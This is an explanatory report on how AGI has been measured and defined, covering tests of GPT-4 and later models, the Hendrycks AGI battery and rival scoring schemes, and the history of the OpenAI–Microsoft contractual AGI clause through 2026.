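Martínez also checked the score by running GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times. It got 75.6 percent of the answers right on average, almost exactly the original result. The essay score was more doubtful, because the lawyers who marked the essays for the original study had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

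The researchers who ran the original exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the dispute is about GPT-4's percentile, and it almost certainly passed. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach the passing score of 270. The graders gave it 140, so it would have failed only if they had overscored the essays by more than 28 points.

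Martínez also found that GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice questions depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 percent right with no extra guidance and 79.5 percent right with instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at about the 48th and 82nd percentiles. If a law relied on test scores, a model could land on either side of the threshold depending on how the tester prompted it.

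Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence of reasoning, because a candidate who can remember the rules needs to reason less. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of legal text, which in effect made the closed-book exam an open-book one, as Martínez notes.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

One way to separate reasoning from recall is to change the rules of a task that a model does well. Someone who understands addition can add in an unfamiliar number system, if slowly, while someone who has only memorised the answers cannot. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 and three other models.

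"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function f_w that turns a question x into an answer under a set of conditions w. When the task is adding two numbers, x is the pair of numbers and w is the base, which is normally ten. The tests kept f the same and changed w. If a model has learned a general method, its accuracy should hardly fall, provided that the new version is no harder than the old one.

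One of the problems was 59 + 37 in base 11. Base 11 needs an extra digit, A, for ten, and a column carries over when it reaches eleven.

1. In the right-hand column, 9 + 7 makes sixteen, which is one eleven and five left over. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 5 + 3 + 1 makes nine. Write 9.

The answer is 95. A model that used ordinary arithmetic instead of following the instruction would get 96.

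A model might also fail because it did not understand the instruction. To check, Wu and colleagues asked a much simpler question about each new rule. In base 11, for example, they asked what number comes after 11A (the answer is 120). GPT-4 answered 91 percent of these correctly but got only 56.5 percent of the additions right. It got 38.6 percent right in base 9, compared with 98.2 percent in base 10.

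The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the other tasks, in percent, when Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Score | Simple check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 98.2 | Base 9 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict what a program prints | 73.5 | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Say whether a conclusion follows | 98.8 | Premises contradict common sense | 82.7 | 97.4 |
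| Say whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8 | Knights and bishops swap places | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Place objects in a room by compass direction | 98.0 | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Draw an object with code | 86.0 | Upside down | 51.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing, which would score 50 percent, when judging chess openings on the altered board, although it could always say where the pieces stood. With the compass reversed, it did worse than guessing, which would score about 17 percent. It did best on logic problems with false premises, which it could usually solve. For example, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants.

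Like Bubeck, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 draw a unicorn, but they used a different programming language and then asked for it upside down or on its side. The altered drawings were often simpler or worse, and in some the model struggled to produce a recognisable object. If GPT-4 had a full concept of a unicorn, drawing one in a different orientation should not have been so hard.

These results do not show that GPT-4 merely recited. Wu and colleagues chose only additions whose answer in the new base differs from the answer in base ten. A model that only recalled ordinary sums would have scored zero in base 9, but GPT-4 scored 38.6 percent. After seeing 16 worked examples, it reached 88.4 percent in base 9, still well short of its 99.9 percent in base ten. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

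The researchers acknowledge some weaknesses in the study. An altered task may be harder in itself, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. The altered versions may also have appeared in the training data, in which case GPT-4's scores overstate its ability. The most serious gap is that the researchers didn't test people on the tasks. They expect that people would cope given enough time, which is plausible for addition, but many adults might also struggle with a reversed compass. The study shows that GPT-4's ability depended heavily on familiar conditions, but not how much more heavily than a person's does.

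### Puzzles that need little knowledge

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) compares the models' scores with human scores on puzzles in the style of ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet left out language and learned symbols, so training on vast amounts of internet text should be of little help.

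Chollet's puzzles are often hard for people too, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote 480 easier ones for *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 30 for each of 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Someone who has grasped an idea should be able to solve most of its puzzles. People recruited online solved 91 percent overall, while GPT-4 solved at most 25 percent.

That first comparison was arguably unfair to GPT-4, because its instructions were very brief. Mitchell and colleagues repeated it with fuller instructions and a solved example, and allowed GPT-4 three guesses, as many as people had been given. Its score rose to 33 percent. It did best on puzzles about top and bottom, solving about 60 percent, and worst on those about extracting objects, solving 13 percent. People scored at least 83 percent on every type of puzzle.

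GPT-4 also had to read the grids as rows of numbers, whereas people saw pictures. Mitchell and colleagues tried to remove this disadvantage by giving images to GPT-4V, the version that accepts them. They used only the 48 simplest puzzles, which the earlier study had included to check that its participants were paying attention. People solved 95 percent of these and the text version of GPT-4 solved 69 percent, but GPT-4V solved no more than 25 percent. Its low score reflects trouble reading images more than trouble reasoning, since it could not reliably copy a grid from an image into text.

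A simple program won a 2020 contest on Chollet's puzzles by trying out combinations of grid operations that its programmer had written by hand. It solved 52 percent of the 480 easier puzzles, well ahead of GPT-4, but it could do nothing else, so a high score on such puzzles does not prove general intelligence. A low score is stronger evidence that a system is not an AGI, because an AGI should be able to do what almost any adult can. On this evidence, GPT-4 in 2023 was clearly below the human level at finding simple rules from a few examples.

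Later models have overtaken GPT-4, so its failures, though real, were not permanent limits of language models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports results on the same 480 puzzles for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three scored far above GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 that answers without this step. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder sequel to Chollet's original test.

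### The case that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, the well-known computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI, a much bolder conclusion than Bubeck's. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig was at Stanford University after many years at Google.

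Agüera y Arcas and Norvig contrast these models with systems like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The new models could cover many topics and languages, do many kinds of task and handle several kinds of data. The ability to learn a new task is especially important, in their view, because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of.

They compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first AGIs, despite their flaws. They think fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would take a superintelligence.

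Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not base their argument on exams. They accept that passing a law exam does not fully qualify a model to be a lawyer, and they warn that people tend to mistake fluent language for intelligence. But they object to critics who demand that an AGI be built in a particular way, for example with explicit rules of logic. They say a system that passes a well-designed test should not be faulted for how it works inside.

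Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that the models perform competently at almost any information task that people can do, that can be put into words and that has a measurable result. Adding in base 9 is such a task, and Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got most of the sums wrong. But it got most of them right after seeing 16 examples, and learning from examples is the ability that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prize.

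The comparison with ENIAC is weaker. Engineers could tell from ENIAC's design that it was general, because it could repeat instructions and choose between them. No feature of a language model's design shows whether it is general, so people have to judge that from how well it does on many tasks. Poor results on simple variations of those tasks are therefore evidence against its generality, not just a flaw to fix later.

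In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) described the article as one of many premature announcements. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Marcus also uses a different definition of AGI, quoted by Baum and Villasenor, which requires it to be about as resourceful and reliable as a human. GPT-4 clearly fails this test, though it would pass one that required only breadth.

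GPT-4 also fails the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. Baum and Villasenor looked at a list of the most common jobs in the United States in March 2023, which began with cashiers, food preparation workers and stocking associates. Most of the top ten jobs needed far more manual skill than any robot had, so GPT-4 would not have come close to meeting the definition even with a perfect score on every written test.

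Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly answered this by arguing that general intelligence should be scored on many dimensions rather than judged with a single yes or no, but they did not supply a scorecard. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues published one covering ten abilities, and GPT-4 scored 27 percent.

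## The 2025 test battery that scored GPT-4 at 27 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues published their scorecard in October 2025. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claim that AGI was already here. They define AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult and use that definition to give AI systems an AGI score. Under this definition, a system that scores 100 percent is AGI.

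### From human intelligence tests to ten abilities

The battery is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of digits are also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as word fluency at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this structure.

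Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of ten broad abilities 10 percent of the score, though they do not claim that all ten matter equally. Among people, scores on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems predict results on other tests well, which would be a reason to give reasoning extra weight. They kept the weights equal because they doubt that the same is true of AI.

The same doubt applies to the rest of the theory, which describes how abilities go together in people. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but a language model may be able to solve the problems without remembering the conversation. A test that reliably indicates a broad ability in people may therefore not do so in machines.

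### How the grading works

Each broad ability consists of narrower ones worth a few points each, and many of these have a pass mark. A model earns the two points for arithmetic if it scores more than 95 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. To earn the four points for not making things up, it must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA without searching the internet.

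The test of induction, or working out a hidden rule, uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present each set in words and in pictures. In each format, a model scores zero below the human median, one point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. A model at the 60th percentile in words and the 30th in pictures would score 1 out of 4. A model at the 49th percentile in both would score zero, the same as a model that solved no puzzles.

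Graders administer the battery by hand. It is a list of task descriptions with examples, and graders can use better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed set of questions because companies sometimes train their models on questions much like those in a test. They advise graders to reword questions or write similar new ones. Two graders may therefore give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. But unless someone measures how much graders disagree, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

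### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Each ability in the table is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-4 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Current affairs, popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Letters within words, long documents, proofreading |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Geometry, calculus, harder algebra and probability |
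| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Everything |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Everything except text |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Everything |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Everything |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

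GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as a text-only model, as it was when first released to the public. The later version that accepted images might have earned two points for describing pictures.

GPT-4 scored zero for memory storage, which measures what a model remembers between conversations. A grader might give the model a phone number or a 3,000-word story, then ask about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other activity. The session must be new because otherwise the model could look back at the earlier text. GPT-4 began every session afresh, so it could not pass. GPT-5 also scored zero.

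GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning because it missed the pass mark in deduction, induction, planning, adapting to rules that change without warning, and theory of mind (working out what someone else believes or wants). The pass marks are high; planning, for instance, requires at least 90 percent on each of two tests. The results of Wu and colleagues and of Mitchell and colleagues show that GPT-4 could reason somewhat, though below the level the battery requires, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in calling its reasoning negligible.

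Some pass marks are much easier to reach than others. GPT-4 earned all three points for writing although its GRE essays had reached only about the 54th percentile, whereas full marks for induction require the 90th percentile.

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Ten of these came from vision and hearing, which the text-only GPT-4 did not have, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. So about a third of the apparent progress toward AGI came from adding new kinds of input and output.

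Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the battery, and Laura Hiscott, a journalist at AI Frontiers, discuss the remaining gaps in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 percent of the SimpleQA questions, far above the 5 percent limit, while Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often. The best models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles in words than in pictures. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining apparent weakness in reasoning was probably due to weak visual perception. GPT-4V had shown the same weakness on Mitchell and colleagues' grids.

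### Other ways to combine the ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. They call their weights one choice among many and warn that the total could mislead. In their example, a system that scored 90 percent but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

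One alternative is to leave out vision and hearing, since blind and deaf people can be as intelligent as anyone else. GPT-4 then has 27 of the remaining 80 points:

27 / 80 ≈ 34 percent.

GPT-5 has 47 of 80 points, or about 59 percent. But the battery also tests images and sounds under other headings, including in eight of the ten points for working memory and two of the points for reasoning. Leaving those out too favours a text-only model, but GPT-4 still has only 27 of 70 points, or about 39 percent.

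A stricter alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If any score is zero, so is the mean. GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 had one, so both get zero. This is too crude to be useful because it hides all the progress between the two models.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle course. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a mind depends on its weakest parts. He uses a formula that covers several kinds of average:

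M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages of full marks, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. A system with only two abilities, one at 90 and the other at 10, would have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system with 50 in both would get 50 on all three.

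Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent. He started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues reported, but this makes little difference.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten abilities | 27 | 57 |
| Without vision and hearing | 34 | 59 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 |

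A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He then reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but that figure depends almost entirely on which tiny number he chose. If he had replaced the zero with 1 percent, the geometric mean would have been about 39. His main measure is much less sensitive to this choice.

Fourati says his results are closer to the models' scores on some hard benchmarks than the simple total is. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on a difficult set of reasoning tasks. This is weak support because the two models took different tests, and there is no reason a percentage on a puzzle set should equal a percentage of human intelligence.

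His measure also penalizes a single gap heavily. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get only about 38 percent. Some people with severe amnesia still reason normally, and it would be odd to say that they had lost more than half of their intelligence. On the other hand, few employers would hire someone who forgot each day's work overnight. How much to deduct for one missing ability depends on what the score is for.

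### A different scale that puts GPT-4 at 58

In April 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute gave GPT-4 a score of 58 for general intelligence, more than double its AGI score. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* measures something else. Krakauer starts from a discovery that the psychologist Charles Spearman made in 1904: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explains this. Krakauer wanted to know whether language models show the same pattern, and worked as follows:

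1. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. He had results for only 42 percent of the possible combinations.
2. He picked out the 19 models that had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.
3. He put the five benchmarks on a common scale, so that each had the same average and spread.
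4. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the five scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum, G, accounted for 90 percent of the variation. In people, the equivalent figure is typically 40 to 60 percent.
5. He calculated G for each model and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100.

The last step uses the weakest and strongest models in the sample:

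score = 100 × (G − G_lowest) / (G_highest − G_lowest)

Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0 and OpenAI's o1-preview gets 100. GPT-3.5 gets 14, GPT-4 gets 58 and GPT-4o gets 86.

No people took part, so the scale has no mark for human ability. A score of 58 means that GPT-4 was a little more than halfway from Llama 2 to o1-preview. If someone extended the scale to a new model as far above o1-preview as o1-preview is above GPT-4, the top would move from 100 to 142 points. GPT-4's score would then drop to 58/142, or about 41 out of 100, even though GPT-4 had not changed. It would therefore be a serious mistake to quote the 58 as a measure of how close GPT-4 was to AGI.

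Krakauer warns that his sample of nineteen models is too small for firm statistical conclusions. The models also aren't independent. Companies build each new model to beat earlier ones on well-known benchmarks, so scores on different tests rise together over time. When he removed this trend, G accounted for 77 percent of the variation instead of 90.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in how much G explains. G accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent among those from the next six months. He thinks companies had begun to specialise, which is plausible, but each group contained only seven models. He also saw signs of a second factor, related to long chains of reasoning, but could not confirm it with the four models he had.

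A much larger study by Ilić and Gignac in 2024 covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they also found a strong general factor, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, but preferred to call it "achievement" instead of intelligence. The models' results looked like crystallised intelligence (using knowledge one already has), and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). GPT-4's AGI scores fit this description well, with 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning.

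### Scores since GPT-5

When Hendrycks and colleagues published the battery in October 2025, they wrote that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. The year has passed, but the forecast is hard to check properly because their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

Models have improved since then. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. Like Krakauer's scale, the index measures models against one another, so it shows substantial progress since GPT-4 but not how much remains before AGI. Later models have probably narrowed GPT-5's gap in induction, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

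Memory storage will probably decide when a model gets close to 100 percent. A model that cannot retain anything new between sessions can score at most 90 percent. Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary engineering can close most of the other gaps, but that lasting memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who helped write the test, personally estimates a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

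### Google DeepMind's alternative

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticised earlier attempts to measure AGI, including the Hendrycks battery, for covering too little of human thought and lacking solid comparisons with people. The complaint about comparisons is partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues took some of their pass marks from human results, but others are round numbers, such as 80 percent on several tests of visual reasoning.

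DeepMind's ten faculties fall into two groups:

- Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions.
- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Metacognition means knowing how one's own mind works, including what one does not know. Executive functions include planning and resisting distractions. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends on computer hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they would still measure it for every task. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 percent of the score, so a model could gain points just by running on faster chips.

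DeepMind would publish a profile of the ten faculties without a total score, which avoids the argument over how to weight them. It also wants to keep the test questions private and have an independent organisation audit the tests and results. It would report each result with an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because the same model can give very different answers to the same question.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off internet search for many of their tests, while DeepMind would normally test a system with whatever tools come built in. But DeepMind concedes that looking up a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory. Krakauer objects to testing a modern model without tools, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

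DeepMind has a testing plan but no scores yet. The profiles in its paper describe hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests for several of the faculties. Burnell and colleagues announced that Google was offering $200,000 in prizes to fill the gaps with new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. GPT-4 may never get a DeepMind profile because OpenAI has retired it.

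### What a regulator could do with a score

A regulator could use the ten scores to check a claim that a model is AGI. Anyone who claimed that GPT-4 was AGI would have had to explain why a system that could not remember a phone number from one session to the next should qualify. A law could also require companies to publish the ten scores for each major model, along with the name of the grader, the version tested and the tools allowed. Changes in the scores would help officials decide what to examine next. For example, if a new model began to score well on memory storage, its behaviour might change over weeks of use, so single-session tests would no longer be enough.

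The battery's total score would make a poor trigger for legal duties, because graders need a finished model to test. A developer knows the training compute earlier, and it is also a rough guide to ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research, including Ilić and Gignac's study, that found a strong correlation between compute and ability. A legal threshold would also give companies a reason to dispute every point, and the battery leaves many points to a grader's judgement.

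Companies could easily avoid such a threshold. A text-only model can score at most 70 percent, however well it reasons, because the other points require images or sound. If a law applied at 75 percent, a company could stay outside it by leaving out image and audio processing, even though its model might still write software that breaks into a power grid.

The score does not measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and systems that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The battery gives no points for either ability. It also does not measure what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, such as a tendency to take risks.

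## OpenAI's contract clause on AGI and its 2026 statement that AGI has arrived

For nearly seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies twice changed how they would decide whether it had, then dropped the condition in April 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived.

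### The 2019 contract

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to create AGI for the benefit of humanity. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, the cost of the work led OpenAI to add a for-profit arm in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) identifies this phrase as the first public trace of the AGI clause.

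The contract became public only as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI in almost the same words.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not have covered an AGI. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of its structure, under which the board decides when OpenAI has attained AGI, and such a system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP (intellectual property) includes the models and the methods for making them. The clause let the non-profit take Microsoft's money without promising it rights to AGI, which the non-profit existed to control.

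Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became a bigger risk once Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that the technology had reached AGI.

The first public dispute over the definition was about GPT-4. In a 2024 lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Musk argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board never took that view, and the contract's wording supports the board. GPT-4 was not highly autonomous, and it could not have done most of the common jobs on Baum and Villasenor's list. A stronger model would have been harder to judge, because the definition does not specify which work counts or how to measure whether a system outperforms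 people at it.

### The $100 billion test

The companies made the definition more concrete in 2023. A year later, The Information obtained the details from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes its report. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its first backers, including Microsoft, the maximum returns they were entitled to. OpenAI had capped those returns, and the total came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

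The reported profit threshold may have been no easier to check than "most economically valuable work", because its wording refers to an *ability* to generate profits. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, AGI was many years away by definition, regardless of what the models could do. If the ability was enough, someone would have had to forecast what a system might earn, and the parties could have argued over that forecast as easily as over the meaning of AGI.

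The profit test made sense as a commercial term because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough for it to pay investors everything it owed them. But it was a poor measure of intelligence, since a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people want. It would be even worse as a legal trigger for safety duties, because a system can help someone break into a hospital's computers without earning its developer anything.

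### The independent panel

Until OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) lists the loss of that sole power among the concessions Microsoft appeared to have won. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion, in OpenAI's for-profit company.

Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced jointly with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration would also have had less effect than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Microsoft still stood to lose the exclusivity of its rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

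The panel protected Microsoft against the main risk it faced, that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. OpenAI had a motive to do this because it stood to gain from the declaration. The announced terms gave the panel no role if OpenAI built an AGI and didn't declare it. This was harmless in a deal between two companies, because Microsoft would have kept its rights for longer. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test its members would apply.

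The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits based on computing power. The companies set these limits far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Either company could work out in advance, without experts, whether a planned model would exceed them.

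The Decoder notes that Altman, whose company depended on the term AGI, had called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were aiming instead for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. OpenAI would again decide whether it had reached its own goal.

### How the companies dropped the trigger

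On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved AGI had not changed.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, and the announcement did not mention AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's president confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

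| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
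| Cloud services that may offer OpenAI's products | Only Microsoft's Azure for the API until AGI | Any |

The companies said the amendment would simplify their partnership and make it more predictable. In effect, they substituted dates and a sum of money for an event that nobody could define. OpenAI could now sell its API through other clouds without waiting for AGI, and Microsoft no longer risked losing its payments if OpenAI declared AGI. The panel that would verify such a declaration had been in the contract for six months, and OpenAI had announced none.

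The contract therefore never led to a ruling on whether any model was AGI, but it shows how two well-advised companies with a lot of money at stake dealt with the term. They first left it to one side's judgement, then added a financial test, then appointed outside judges, and finally dropped it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but personally believed that OpenAI had reached it, saying "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

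Brockman was vague about which model had reached AGI. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, summarised in Chinese by Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn, he said that most people would place the threshold for AGI at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces this exchange from the technology site The New Stack. In Siegler's view, AGI had become a marketing term and Brockman was using it that way.

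Altman had said much the same on a podcast a few days earlier, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society (2026) points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold.

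At the same launch, OpenAI applied another threshold that, unlike Brockman's remark about AGI, led to precautions. Under its preparedness framework, the company's own set of safety rules, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

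### The evidence for calling GPT-6 Astra AGI

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are among the best evidence in its favour. The first two tests in Chollet's ARC series are fixed puzzles with coloured grids. The third, released in March 2026, puts the system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions in words. The system has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and then plan its actions. When the test came out, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

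Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup used for every company's models. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent. On 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's comparison group.

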